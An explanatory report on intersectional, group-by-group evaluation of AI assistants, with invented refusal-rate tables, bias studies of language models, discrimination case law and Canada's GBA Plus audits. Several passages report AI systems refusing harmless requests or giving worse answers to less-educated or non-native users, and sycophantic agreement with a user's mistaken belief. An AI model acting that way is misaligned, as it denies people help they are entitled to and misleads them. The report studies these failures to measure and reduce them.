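# Intersectional disaggregated evaluation: measuring how AI assistants treat combinations of user groups

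## What it means to evaluate an assistant group by group

A disaggregated evaluation measures a system's behaviour separately for different groups instead of reporting one average for everybody. Researchers now use these evaluations to check whether AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer the same request equally well whoever sends it. An intersectional evaluation does this for groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as non-native speakers with little schooling. The term "intersectional" comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who used it for discrimination against Black women that neither race nor gender alone explains.

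Breaking down results by group is older than AI. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results to be broken down by race, gender and age. To show why this matters, they describe a test set with 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong scores 90%, so the overall score doesn't show that the system is useless to group B.

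A single-axis analysis splits the result by one attribute at a time, such as gender alone or race alone. Most audits of language models still do only this, according to *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026). The alternative is to cross the attributes in a table and report the result for each cell. The people in a cell share a combination of attribute values and form an intersectional subgroup. Two attributes with two values each give four subgroups. In the formal definition from *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024), each attribute has a finite list of values, a subgroup *a* takes one value from each list, and the evaluation estimates a number μ(*a*), such as an error rate, for every *a*.

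### A worked example

Suppose four groups of users send an assistant the same harmless requests, and it refuses some of them. These are false refusals, because the assistant should have answered every request. The figures in this example are invented.

| Share of harmless requests refused | More schooling | Less schooling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Non-native speakers | 7% | 13% | 10% |
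| Average | 5.5% | 9.5% | 7.5% |

The main effect of an attribute is the average difference it makes on its own. Assuming the four groups are the same size, the main effect is 5 points for language (10% against 5%) and 4 points for schooling (9.5% against 5.5%). A single-axis analysis would report those two differences but not the 13%.

An additive prediction is the result to expect if the separate effects of language and schooling simply add up. Comparing it with the last group's actual result shows whether that group's disadvantage is more than the sum of the two effects. The rate for native speakers with more schooling is 4%. Having less schooling raises the rate by 2 points among native speakers, and being a non-native speaker raises it by 3 points among people with more schooling. The additive prediction for non-native speakers with less schooling is therefore 4 + 2 + 3 = 9%. Their actual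 rate is 13%, and the 4-point difference is the interaction. It can also be calculated as a difference of differences, since less schooling raises the rate by 6 points for non-native speakers and by 2 points for native speakers. Of the 9-point gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, 5 points come from the separate effects and 4 from the interaction.

The measured interaction depends on the starting point of the prediction, even when the assistant's behavior is the same. Rahul and colleagues start from the mean of the whole population and add each attribute's average shift away from it. In the invented table the mean is 7.5%, non-native speakers sit 2.5 points above it and people with less schooling 2 points above it, so the prediction for the last cell is 12%, 1 point below the actual 13%. This convention spreads the interaction over all four cells, each of which differs from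 its prediction by 1 point, whereas the first convention puts all of it in one cell. Mixing the two conventions hides the interaction. Adding the main effects of 5 and 4 points to the reference group's 4% gives exactly 13%, as if there were no interaction, and simple algebra shows that this sum equals the last cell's value whatever the four numbers are.

A large gap between two groups can arise without any interaction. *Intersectional equity in health care* (Nyamande, Mosquera and colleagues, 2020) used survey answers from about 23,000 people in northern Sweden to compare the share of each group that had seen a general practitioner in the previous three months. The share was 8.2 percentage points higher among women with less education than among men with more. Education accounted for 4.4 points of this gap and gender for 3.8, while the interaction was only 0.03 points and far from statistically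 significant. Much of the gap also reflected the women's poorer health, and it shrank to 2.6 points once the researchers adjusted for need. An evaluator testing an assistant can avoid that complication by sending an identical request on behalf of every group.

The Swedish figures do not show that the combination was unimportant. *Understanding unequal ageing*, a paper on intersectionality and the life course, argues that finding no interaction does not rule out intersectional disadvantage, because intersectionality is a framework for understanding social power, which a single statistical term cannot refute. A user whose requests fail 9% of the time because two biases add up is also still worse off than one whose requests fail 4% of the time. The size of the subgroup's gap measures how badly the assistant serves those people, while the interaction helps explain how the gap arises.

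### Three kinds of study

Researchers use the word "persona" for three kinds of prompt that can all include the same identity, which is one reason readers confuse the results. For example, the identity might be a woman who left school at fifteen and speaks Spanish at home, and the subject might be a rental contract. A researcher can write a question about the contract in her voice, mention her background, and record the model's answer. The researcher can also describe her to the model and ask whether a landlord should accept her as a tenant, or tell the model to *be* her and say what she thinks of the contract.

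Only the first design observes how a model treats a user. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) distinguish "first-person" fairness, towards the person in the chat, from "third-person" fairness, towards people whom a system ranks for a loan or a job. In one of their examples, the user asks for 5 simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning depended on whether the name stored for the user was Ashley or Anthony. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference disappeared. A single pair of answers therefore proves little, and evaluators need to compare many repetitions.

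In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) collected real data of the kind shown in the invented table. They put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions, varying the user's education and English proficiency, and tested three models from that time. Accuracy fell most for less educated users who were also non-native English speakers. The paper calls such effects "compounded", which could mean either that the separate effects add together or that they interact.

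Studies of how a model treats the people it is asked about have a longer history than studies of how it treats its users. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that the older kind cannot stand in for the newer. The two measure different harms. A model might never recommend against a Black job applicant or use gendered adjectives in a reference letter, yet still give vaguer medical advice to users whose messages suggest low status.

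A model's score on one bias test may not predict its score on another. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten published or purpose-built bias tests, mainly about gender and occupation, on ten frontier models. Two of the tests were no longer informative because the models nearly always gave the neutral answer. The other eight all detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The direction of the bias also depended on the test format. When made to choose between two equal candidates, the models mostly favoured women, but their free writing followed the male stereotype. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews earlier work in which associations between words and social groups, measured inside the models, did not reliably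 correlate with what the models did in applications.

Studies of described people can identify combinations of attributes that need further testing. Rahul and colleagues had models fill in questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian personas and looked for pairs of attributes that interact. They say that they measured what models attribute to people, not harm, and they treat the combinations they flagged as candidates for closer scrutiny. That seems the right way to use the results. If a model attributes more anxiety to a certain combination of identities, someone should check whether users with that combination get different advice.

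Role-play is further from the user again. The wording can be very close to that of the second kind: *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) contrasts "You are a Hispanic woman" with "Think of a Hispanic woman". The difference matters all the same. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models predict whether an argument would persuade a particular person, and all eight predicted persuasion more readily when they played that person than when they judged as observers. (Confusingly, that paper labels the role-play condition "first-person", the very term that Eloundou and colleagues use for the treatment of users.)

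Assigning a model a persona also changes how often it refuses requests. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) gave 192 personas to seven models and found that the personas affected task performance, expressed attitudes and refusal rates. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a frontier model given the identity of a non-programmer hedged and declined to write code, although nothing in its prompt told it to. This exploratory observation shows how the model portrayed a librarian who does not code. The experiment did not test whether the model would refuse a librarian who asked for code. Role-play can show what a model has learned to associate with a group, and those associations are a reason to test how it treats users from that group.

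### What the tests measure

An assistant writes free text, so an evaluator has to decide what to count. Three behaviours recur in this literature.

Refusal is the simplest outcome to compare across groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote a reply in which Claude declined a science question because it "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude answered such questions correctly for other users.

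Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. For example, a user with flu writes that she is sure leftover antibiotics will clear it up, and the assistant tells her that this sounds sensible. Most research on sycophancy measures how much a model defers to the user's beliefs, and Abeliuk and colleagues rightly distinguish this deference from differences that depend on who the user is. A disaggregated test combines the two by keeping the mistaken belief fixed, varying the person who holds it, and comparing how often the assistant agrees.

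Quality of advice covers the remaining differences between responses when the assistant neither refuses to help nor merely echoes the user. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of two people who send the same request for help with a salary negotiation. One gets assertive tactics and the other gets hedged suggestions, and neither would notice a problem without seeing the other's answer.

An assistant can treat groups alike in one of these behaviours and differently in another, so a clean result on one is weak evidence about the others. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) sent 30 requests for career advice under each of eight identities and recorded no refusals. Average answer length also varied little, from about 145 to 155 words. The emotional warmth of the answers did differ between identities, which an evaluation that counted only refusals would have missed. The paper reports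 no consistent direction across models for politeness.

### Two kinds of harm

When an assistant serves one group worse than another, the harm can be the worse service itself or what people lose because of it. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a taxonomy built from a review of computing research, calls the first a quality-of-service harm, in which the system works less well for some groups, who then feel shut out, spend extra effort to get the same result, or go without the benefit. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritised dialects of English, and that typing errors widened the gap.

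The second is an allocative harm, an unfair distribution of opportunities, resources or information. Herlihy and colleagues describe a hospital that uses a model to choose which discharged patients receive intensive follow-up care. If the model overlooks one subgroup's sicker patients, those patients miss out on that care, even if the software runs smoothly. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) places a quality-of-service harm at the moment the system produces its output, whereas an allocative harm may follow later, sometimes through a human reviewer's decision.

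The line is blurred for assistants because they mostly hand out information. Poole-Dayan and colleagues class the unequal supply of reliable answers as an allocative harm, and the taxonomy allows this because its definition includes withholding information. The 13% refusal rate in the invented example primarily measures quality of service. Some of those users will rephrase the question and lose only a few minutes, but someone who asked how to appeal against the loss of a benefit, and gave up, may miss the deadline. Telling these cases apart would require following people after the conversation ends. Poole-Dayan and colleagues worked with written biographies and did not measure effects on actual users.

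## How single-attribute results mislead

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women sued the carmaker and their union over layoffs at the company's St. Louis assembly plant. The company laid off its newest workers first, and the women argued that this rule prolonged the effects of its earlier refusal to hire Black women. A federal district court in Missouri had to decide whether they could sue as Black women.

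The numbers appear in the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 by laying off people hired after May 24, 1968. About a quarter of the plant's workers lost their jobs, including every Black woman in production. Other women had worked there before 1970, in the seat and upholstery department.

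The district court looked at sex and race separately. General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the judge saw no past sex discrimination that the seniority rule could prolong, and he dismissed that claim. He recommended moving the race claim into another lawsuit against the company, although the women objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. The court would consider "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". It had found no earlier decision treating Black women as a protected class, and it feared that new classes would multiply without limit. Groups also multiply quickly for evaluators of AI systems, since ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 subgroups.

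The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning. It upheld part of the ruling on other grounds, after two new Supreme Court decisions, and sent the rest back.

Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that the district court had defined sex discrimination by white women's experience and race discrimination by Black men's. On that view, the law protects Black women only where their experience matches that of white women or Black men. White men who sue for reverse discrimination also combine race and sex, but Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected their claims for that reason.

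A second case in the article, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, has the opposite difficulty. Moore had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so the court would not let her represent all women at the company, and she had to prove her case with figures for Black women alone. There were very few of them. Promoting just two would have produced the expected number of Black women supervisors, and the court declined to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. The company-wide figures might have supported her, but she could not use them. (What evaluators can do with such small numbers is a subject for a later section.)

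Crenshaw argues that adding Black women to a framework built around other people's experience does not repair the framework. The statistical part of her criticism still applies directly to disaggregated evaluation, because the district court in effect considered the row and column averages of a crossed table and ignored the cell that the plaintiffs were in.

### Effects that cancel

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that approves Black men and white women and rejects everybody else. If the four groups are the same size, the results look like this:

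| Share approved | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rate is 50% for both men and women, and also for both Black and white applicants. Both main effects are zero, and the whole pattern comes from the interaction between gender and race. The paper calls this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to fix a result.

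Single-attribute results can mislead even when nobody intends them to. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments by Kearns and co-authors in which common methods for making classifiers fair often met the fairness target for each attribute but violated it substantially for combinations of attributes. Finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, although the survey notes that standard machine-learning heuristics make the search practical.

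Exact cancellation is an idealized example, but partial cancellation appears in résumé audits of language models, which study the people being judged rather than the users. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan had models match more than 500 résumés to more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations, varying the names. The models favoured men's names in 52% of tests and women's names in 11%. Among Black-associated names, the pattern reversed: the models favoured women's names in 67% of tests and men's in 15%. An audit by gender alone would have found an advantage for men and missed that Black men fared worst.

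An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomised identities. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. A comparison by race alone would mix the penalty for Black men with the higher scores of Black women. The effects were modest, equivalent to a 1 to 3 percentage point difference in the chance of being hired at a given cut-off. The two audits had different results on whether models favour women, which may be partly explained by Guey and colleagues' finding that the direction of gender bias depends on the test format.

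Another way to examine what a single-attribute score leaves out is to add attributes to existing test items and compare the results. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took items written to test one attribute and inserted a second or third into the description of a person, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The 479,066 new items again concern people described to the model. In one task, the model judges whether a passage contains bias or a stereotype. The scores below are for passages about gender, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

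| Model | Original passage | "White" added | "Black" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.471 | 0.353 | 0.641 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.501 | 0.387 | 0.669 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.576 | 0.507 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.653 | 0.700 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.851 | 0.849 | 0.861 |

For the first three models, the two words clearly moved the score in opposite directions. The mean of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two new scores is 0.497, close to the original 0.471, so reporting one figure for a test set that mixed the two versions would suggest that race hardly mattered. Individual answers behind each score also changed in both directions. When the researchers added "Black", 34% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct answers became wrong and 44% of its wrong answers became correct.

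To see whether any extra word would have the same effect, Zhang and colleagues compared the racial terms with the neutral word "standing" on a different task. Averaged over five models, "standing" changed the score by −0.008, "White" by +0.025 and "Black" by +0.102. The smallest shifts in the benchmark still deserve caution. Qwen3-8B's score on passages about race fell by 0.026 when the researchers added "male", but fewer than 1% of its answers changed, so part of that drop probably comes from a different mix of passages. A lower score on this task means that the model recognises biased text less reliably, not that it treats anyone worse.

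### A small group inside a large one

The worked example of refusal rates earlier in this report used four groups of equal size. Real users don't arrive in equal numbers. Suppose that the assistant behaves exactly as before, but only 100 of its 10,000 users are non-native speakers with less schooling:

| Requests refused | More schooling | Less schooling | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 324 of 8,100 (4%) | 54 of 900 (6%) | 378 of 9,000 (4.2%) |
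| Non-native speakers | 63 of 900 (7%) | 13 of 100 (13%) | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) |
| All | 387 of 9,000 (4.3%) | 67 of 1,000 (6.7%) | 454 of 10,000 (4.5%) |

The four cells have the same rates as in the original example. But the average for non-native speakers has fallen from 10% to 7.6%, and the average for people with less schooling from 9.5% to 6.7%, because the worst-served users now make up a tenth of each group instead of half. Even if the assistant refused every request from those 100 people, the overall rate would only reach 5.4%. An evaluator who writes the test prompts can avoid this by sending the same number for each subgroup, but one who samples real conversations can't control the mix and so has to report the rate for each cell.

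The best-known case is from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that labelled photographs of faces as male or female. The people in the photographs were not the systems' users, and the products are no longer current, but the study's design is still a model for intersectional evaluation.

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined the existing test sets. In one, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the subjects, or 22 people. Misclassifying a third of them would add only about 1.5 percentage points to a system's overall error rate. They therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this set.

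IBM's system had the highest error rate for that group:

| IBM's error rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned | 0.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned | 12.0% | 34.7% | 22.4% |
| All | 5.6% | 20.3% | 12.1% |

The error rate was 20.3% for women when results were split by gender alone, and 22.4% for darker-skinned people when they were split by skin type alone. An evaluator who saw only these two rates would have found a serious problem but missed that the system failed on more than a third of darker-skinned women, well above the additive prediction of 18.8%.

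A fairness measure can dilute a group's results even when the evaluator has combined attributes. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about people described in a text. In one question, store security staff talk to a taxi driver named Jesus Vazquez and a dentist named Gary Walsh, and the model must say which one was not involved in theft. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text reveals who did it.

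One of the study's measures, adapted from Kearns and co-authors, works as follows. For each subgroup *s*, take the gap between its rate of favourable answers and the overall rate, multiply the gap by the subgroup's share of the data, and report the largest product:

max over *s* of |P(favourable) − P(favourable | *s*)| × P(*s*)

A subgroup that makes up 4% of the data can therefore never contribute more than 0.04 to the score, however the model treats it. All six models scored between 0.00 and 0.03, which Boufaied and colleagues describe as low disparity. On a second measure, which compares subgroups directly and ignores their size, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.11 for questions combining race and social class. This means favourable answers were up to three times as frequent for one subgroup as for another. Some of this ratio may come from the questions themselves, because neither measure considers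 which answer was correct. Weighting by size stops a handful of noisy cases from deciding the result, but a near-zero score on the size-weighted measure is weak evidence of how a model treats small groups.

### Attributes that go together

Here an attribute gets the blame for a difference that another one causes. Suppose that an assistant reacts only to signs of schooling, refusing 5% of requests from people with more and 15% from people with less. Suppose also that most of the non-native speakers in the sample have less schooling:

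| Requests refused | More schooling | Less schooling | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 40 of 800 (5%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |
| Non-native speakers | 10 of 200 (5%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

Within each column, language makes no difference to the refusal rate. But a comparison by language alone gives 13% for non-native speakers and 7% for native speakers, so the assistant appears to discriminate against non-native speakers. A developer who trusted that comparison might spend months improving how the model handles imperfect grammar without changing the refusals. Statisticians call this confounding. It can also hide a real effect, if the people a model treats worse on one attribute tend to belong to the group it treats better on another.

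The St. Louis layoffs depended on a correlation of this kind. The seniority rule was based on hiring dates and didn't mention race or sex. But the plant had hired almost no Black women before 1970, so the rule removed nearly all the Black women who worked there.

Buolamwini and Gebru's photographs carry the same risk. Of the African members of parliament, 86% had darker skin, compared with 3% of the Europeans. Each parliament publishes its own portraits, so a difference between skin types could partly be a difference in lighting or image quality between countries. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where 79% of the 437 members in the set had darker skin and 21% had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates.

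Sending the same request on behalf of every subgroup removes such correlations from the sample. They may remain in the cue that identifies the user, because a first name can suggest race, age and class at once, so how a test conveys identity is a separate question.

### Where one attribute was enough

Crossing attributes does not always change the conclusion. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi, 2025) uses written answers about doctors and health collected from 2,170 Kenyans. Models had to predict each person's survey scores for anxiety about seeing a doctor, trust in doctors, health literacy and skill with health-related numbers. The participants were not asking an assistant for help.

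The researchers divided the rate of positive predictions for a disadvantaged group by the rate for a privileged one, so a ratio of 1 means parity. They did this for age, gender, ethnolinguistic group, education and income separately, then for combinations, and they conclude that disparities grow as attributes accumulate. The clearest example is the model mBERT on the anxiety task. Its ratio fell from 0.90 for single attributes to 0.86 for pairs and 0.83 for triples. In a separate analysis with all five attributes combined, the ratio was below 0.72.

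The rest of their results support a milder conclusion, that for most of these models the single-attribute ratios gave a fair picture of the typical combination. They report ratios for four models on four tasks, 16 pairings in all. Between single attributes and combinations of three, only the ratio for mBERT on anxiety moved away from parity by more than 0.01. In 13 of the 16 pairings, the ratio stayed the same or moved closer to parity.

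But these ratios pool many subgroups, so they describe a typical combination rather than the worst one. Oketch and colleagues also measured the largest gap between any subgroup's rate of correctly identified positives and the overall rate. On the trust task, as more attributes were combined, this gap rose from 0.60 to 0.80 for one model, XLM-RoBERTa, and fell from 0.60 to 0.30 for another, mBERT. The analysis included subgroups with as few as two people, so chance could account for much of both changes.

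The evidence from BBQ is also mixed. According to Boufaied and colleagues, the original BBQ study found no clear overall pattern for race combined with gender, and only a small effect for race combined with class. In the newer study, when the text left the answer open, five of the six models correctly answered "unknown" 99% to 100% of the time on race and gender, and 82% to 91% of the time on race and class. The sixth model, Llama 3, a small model from 2024, did so 24% and 46% of the time, respectively.

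When the text did contain the answer, all six models were more accurate on questions about race and class if the correct answer fitted a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, scored 80% on those questions and 67% when the correct answer went against the stereotype. Boufaied and colleagues report the reverse for race and gender in five models, but that finding needs checking. For all six models, the published accuracy on counter-stereotype questions about race and gender is identical, to two decimals, to a bias score that measures something else, which looks like a copying error. The study kept only questions in which the two people differed on both attributes, so it cannot show how much a single-attribute test would have missed.

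Single-attribute results are sufficient when the effects add up and the groups are balanced, because the additive prediction from the overall average then matches every subgroup's rate exactly. The Swedish figures on visits to general practitioners came close to the first condition, with an interaction of only 0.03 points. But single-attribute averages cannot show whether the effects are additive. The classifier that Kearns and co-authors imagined, which approves all Black men and white women and nobody else, has the same averages by race and by gender as one that approves half of every subgroup, so evaluators have to measure each subgroup's rate to distinguish the two.

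## What gender mainstreaming achieved and where it fell short

Governments have been comparing the effects of their policies on different groups for about thirty years. Their main method is gender mainstreaming, in which officials are meant to assess how every public measure would affect women and men before ministers decide on it. Governments promised to attempt this in the Beijing Declaration and Platform for Action, adopted at a United Nations conference on women in 1995. In 1997 the UN's Economic and Social Council defined mainstreaming as assessing what any planned action, including laws and programmes, would mean for women and men, in all areas and at all levels. Under this definition, mainstreaming also includes monitoring and evaluating policies once they are running, and its ultimate goal is gender equality.

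Evaluators of AI systems face many of the same practical problems as governments doing gender mainstreaming. They have to choose the groups, get data on each one and show the results to people who can still change the product. Canada offers unusually good evidence on how gender mainstreaming can go wrong, because its auditors examined it in 2009, 2015 and 2022.

### How Canada does the analysis

Canada committed to gender-based analysis in 1995 and renamed it Gender-based Analysis Plus, or GBA Plus, in 2011. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up on Gender-Based Analysis Plus* (2022), the "plus" refers to other identity factors that can combine with gender, such as age, ethnicity, sexual orientation, disability and geography. The method still starts from gender, an approach the policy scholar Olena Hankivsky has criticised.

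Officials in the department that designs a programme do the analysis themselves. While defining the problem, they should ask how gender and the other factors might affect people's ability to use the programme. They then look for disaggregated data and plan what else to collect to measure the programme's effects later. Their findings go into the documents that ministers read before approving a policy or its funding. Analysts at two central bodies, the Privy Council Office and the Treasury Board Secretariat, check these documents first and can ask for changes. A separate department, Women and Gender Equality Canada, trains officials and monitors how well the system works.

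A parliamentary committee heard that women had higher stress levels than men during the pandemic. Witnesses asked for in-person services from local professionals who understood rural life, and for culturally appropriate support for Indigenous communities. An analysis by gender alone would have shown that women needed more help, but not what kind of help rural and Indigenous women needed.

### Three audits

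In 2009 the auditors found that many departments had not met the 1995 commitment. In 2015 they found that important barriers remained. No government-wide rule obliged departments to do the analysis, senior managers gave it limited review, deadlines were tight and departments lacked capacity. The government responded in 2016 by making GBA Plus mandatory in proposals to cabinet and in requests to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees spending. From 2017 senior managers had to attest that cabinet proposals included it. The Canadian Gender Budgeting Act of 2018 added a yearly public analysis of how existing programmes affect different groups.

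The 2022 audit, which covered April 2016 to January 2022, is therefore a test of what a mandate can achieve. The Auditor General of Canada concluded that progress had been limited. In a 2021 survey of departments and agencies, 77% of respondents named a lack of time or capacity as a barrier, and 67% named a lack of training or tools. About 40% had no formal GBA Plus policy or statement of intent. The new rules had ensured that the documents included an analysis, but had done much less to improve its quality.

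Combining factors, which was the point of the "plus", was a particular weakness. Some departments reported their programmes' effects only by sex or gender, while others used different factors and left out sex and gender. Neither kind of report can show how a programme served disabled women, for example. Officials at Women and Gender Equality Canada told the auditors that they had also seen uneven understanding of intersectionality across the government.

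Gender budgeting means assessing a budget for its effects on women and men. Only half of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, have introduced it at the national level, and Canada is among the smaller number that have written it into law. The auditors still thought Canada could learn from countries such as Sweden, Spain, Mexico and Iceland, where a national gender equality strategy guides the budgeting. Canada had a framework for measuring progress, but many of the framework's targets were too vague for anyone to tell whether the government had met them.

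### Four failures and their lessons for evaluators

Many departments did the analysis late. GBA Plus matters most when officials define the problem, but only 39% of the bodies surveyed in 2021 said they did it at that stage more than 60% of the time. The auditors took this to mean that most bodies did not apply GBA Plus in the initial design phase. The figure does not show this, because a department that applied it at that stage in half of its projects would also fall outside the 39%. The survey was voluntary and relied on departments' own accounts, so the true figure could be lower.

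For an AI assistant, the equivalent stage is when developers decide what it should do, such as which medical questions it should answer. Suppose they don't compare groups until the week before release, and then find that the assistant refuses 13% of harmless requests from non-native speakers with less schooling, as in the invented example at the start of this report. At that point they could only delay the launch or accept the gap. If they had planned for those users from the beginning, they would have had time to change the training data or the refusal rules.

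Departments also lacked data. The Auditor General of Canada examined reports on 76 programmes from 2019–20 and found that over half either had no defined data or reported no strategy for collecting any. The sample was not random, but a preliminary government review of 33 departments' draft reports for the following year found that only about half of programmes had a plan for collecting data. An earlier audit found that three of the five food programmes it examined had not gathered the recipient data needed to show progress on gender and diversity.

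The shortage was worst for the factors that the "plus" had added. The government tracks gender equality with 43 indicators, and the auditors counted how many of them it could break down by each factor:

| Factor | Indicators with data, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Gender or sex | 38 |
| Province | 30 |
| Age | 21 |
| Territory | 17 |
| Immigrant status | 8 |
| Indigeneity | 7 |
| Visible minority | 4 |
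| Sexual orientation | 3 |
| Disability | 0 |

These counts are for one factor at a time. Since only 7 indicators had any data on Indigeneity, at most 7 could compare Indigenous women with Indigenous men. One of the government's targets was to narrow gender gaps in reading and numeracy among young people, "including Indigenous youth". The only indicator for that target was high school test scores, which were not broken down by Indigeneity.

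An evaluator who studies real conversations can have the same problem. If a company never recorded its users' first language or schooling, perhaps for good reasons, nobody can reliably calculate the refusal rate for each combination afterwards. The evaluator has to decide in advance which attributes to record and how, for instance by recruiting volunteers who agree to answer questions about themselves. Using the same groups for each version of a model also lets a later team see whether an update helped one group and harmed another.

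The third failure was that the 2019–20 reporting guidance let departments omit results by gender and other factors without explaining why. Readers could not tell whether a department had found no difference, had found one and not reported it, or had never looked. Under the next year's stricter guidance, departments were to report on every programme or explain why gender and diversity were not relevant to it.

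Reports on AI models that give results for gender and race but do not mention disability leave readers with the same doubt. Evaluators can address this simply by publishing a list of every subgroup they planned to test, with a reason for each one that has no result. "Too few users agreed to take part" and "we could not find a realistic way to signal this identity" are both acceptable reasons, and the next evaluator can use them to decide where to start.

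Finally, a weak analysis had few consequences. The Treasury Board Secretariat told the auditors that its expectations depended on how far a department could foresee a programme's effects and whether methods and data were available in time. A department could therefore get approval for an analysis without data, so it had little incentive to collect any. The central bodies did not check quality systematically either. The Secretariat reviewed 250 of 366 submissions in 2017 and never repeated the review. The Privy Council Office took three samples after 2015, but these were too weak to support conclusions about any one department.

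A developer can do better by deciding before testing how large a gap would delay a release, and by giving that decision to someone outside the product team. But a rule that blocked every product without subgroup data would most affect products for small groups, because data on those groups are scarcest. It would be more sensible to approve a product with incomplete data on condition that the developer supplies the rest by a fixed date, and to withdraw approval if it does not.

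### The case for mainstreaming

The *Follow-up Study of Gender Based Plus Analysis in the Government of Canada* (2026), by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, describes a hearing in November 2023 at which senior officials responded to the audit. Frances McRae, the deputy minister of Women and Gender Equality Canada, said about 250,000 to 300,000 public servants, parliamentarians and ministers' staff had taken courses in GBA Plus. In her view, departments had once thought a few experts would be enough, but had since recognised that everyone working on policy needed to understand the method.

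Graham Flack, the Secretary of the Treasury Board, defended the gaps in the data. He said that collecting data costs money, that each programme needs different data, and that privacy is an obstacle. Parliamentarians had once accused a department of building a "big brother" database when it tried to link anonymised records to get better breakdowns. Flack also said that knowing each applicant's race and sexual orientation would help Parks Canada check whether its reservation service works equally well for everyone, but some people would object to disclosing them to book a park site.

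This is a good argument against demanding every breakdown for every programme, but it does not justify asking for no data or leaving out a group without saying why. Parks Canada, for example, could run a voluntary survey of a sample of visitors and say which groups were too small to report.

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts concluded that the government had made some progress but had more to do. It asked for seven progress reports by June 30, 2026, on topics including feedback to departments, disaggregated data and measurable targets. Its eighth recommendation was that the government give Parliament the GBA Plus results for each bill it introduces. Those results form part of a confidential cabinet document, so members of Parliament could not use them when debating a bill.

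The defenders' best point is that the auditors did not reject the method. All of the auditors' recommendations called for departments to apply it more thoroughly or report on it better, and the government agreed to every one. The auditors examined whether three central bodies had acted on earlier recommendations. They did not compare programmes that had thorough analysis with those that had poor analysis, so their audit cannot show that the analysis fails to help people. The defenders cannot show that it does help either, because departments did not collect the outcome data that would settle the question, and the number of people trained measures only effort.

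McRae also warned against treating intersectionality as a list of identities. People's past experience of institutions shapes how they deal with the government and may explain why some do not want to give it personal data. A breakdown of results shows who fares worse, but an evaluator has to look at how the service works to find out why.

### Rules for automated decisions

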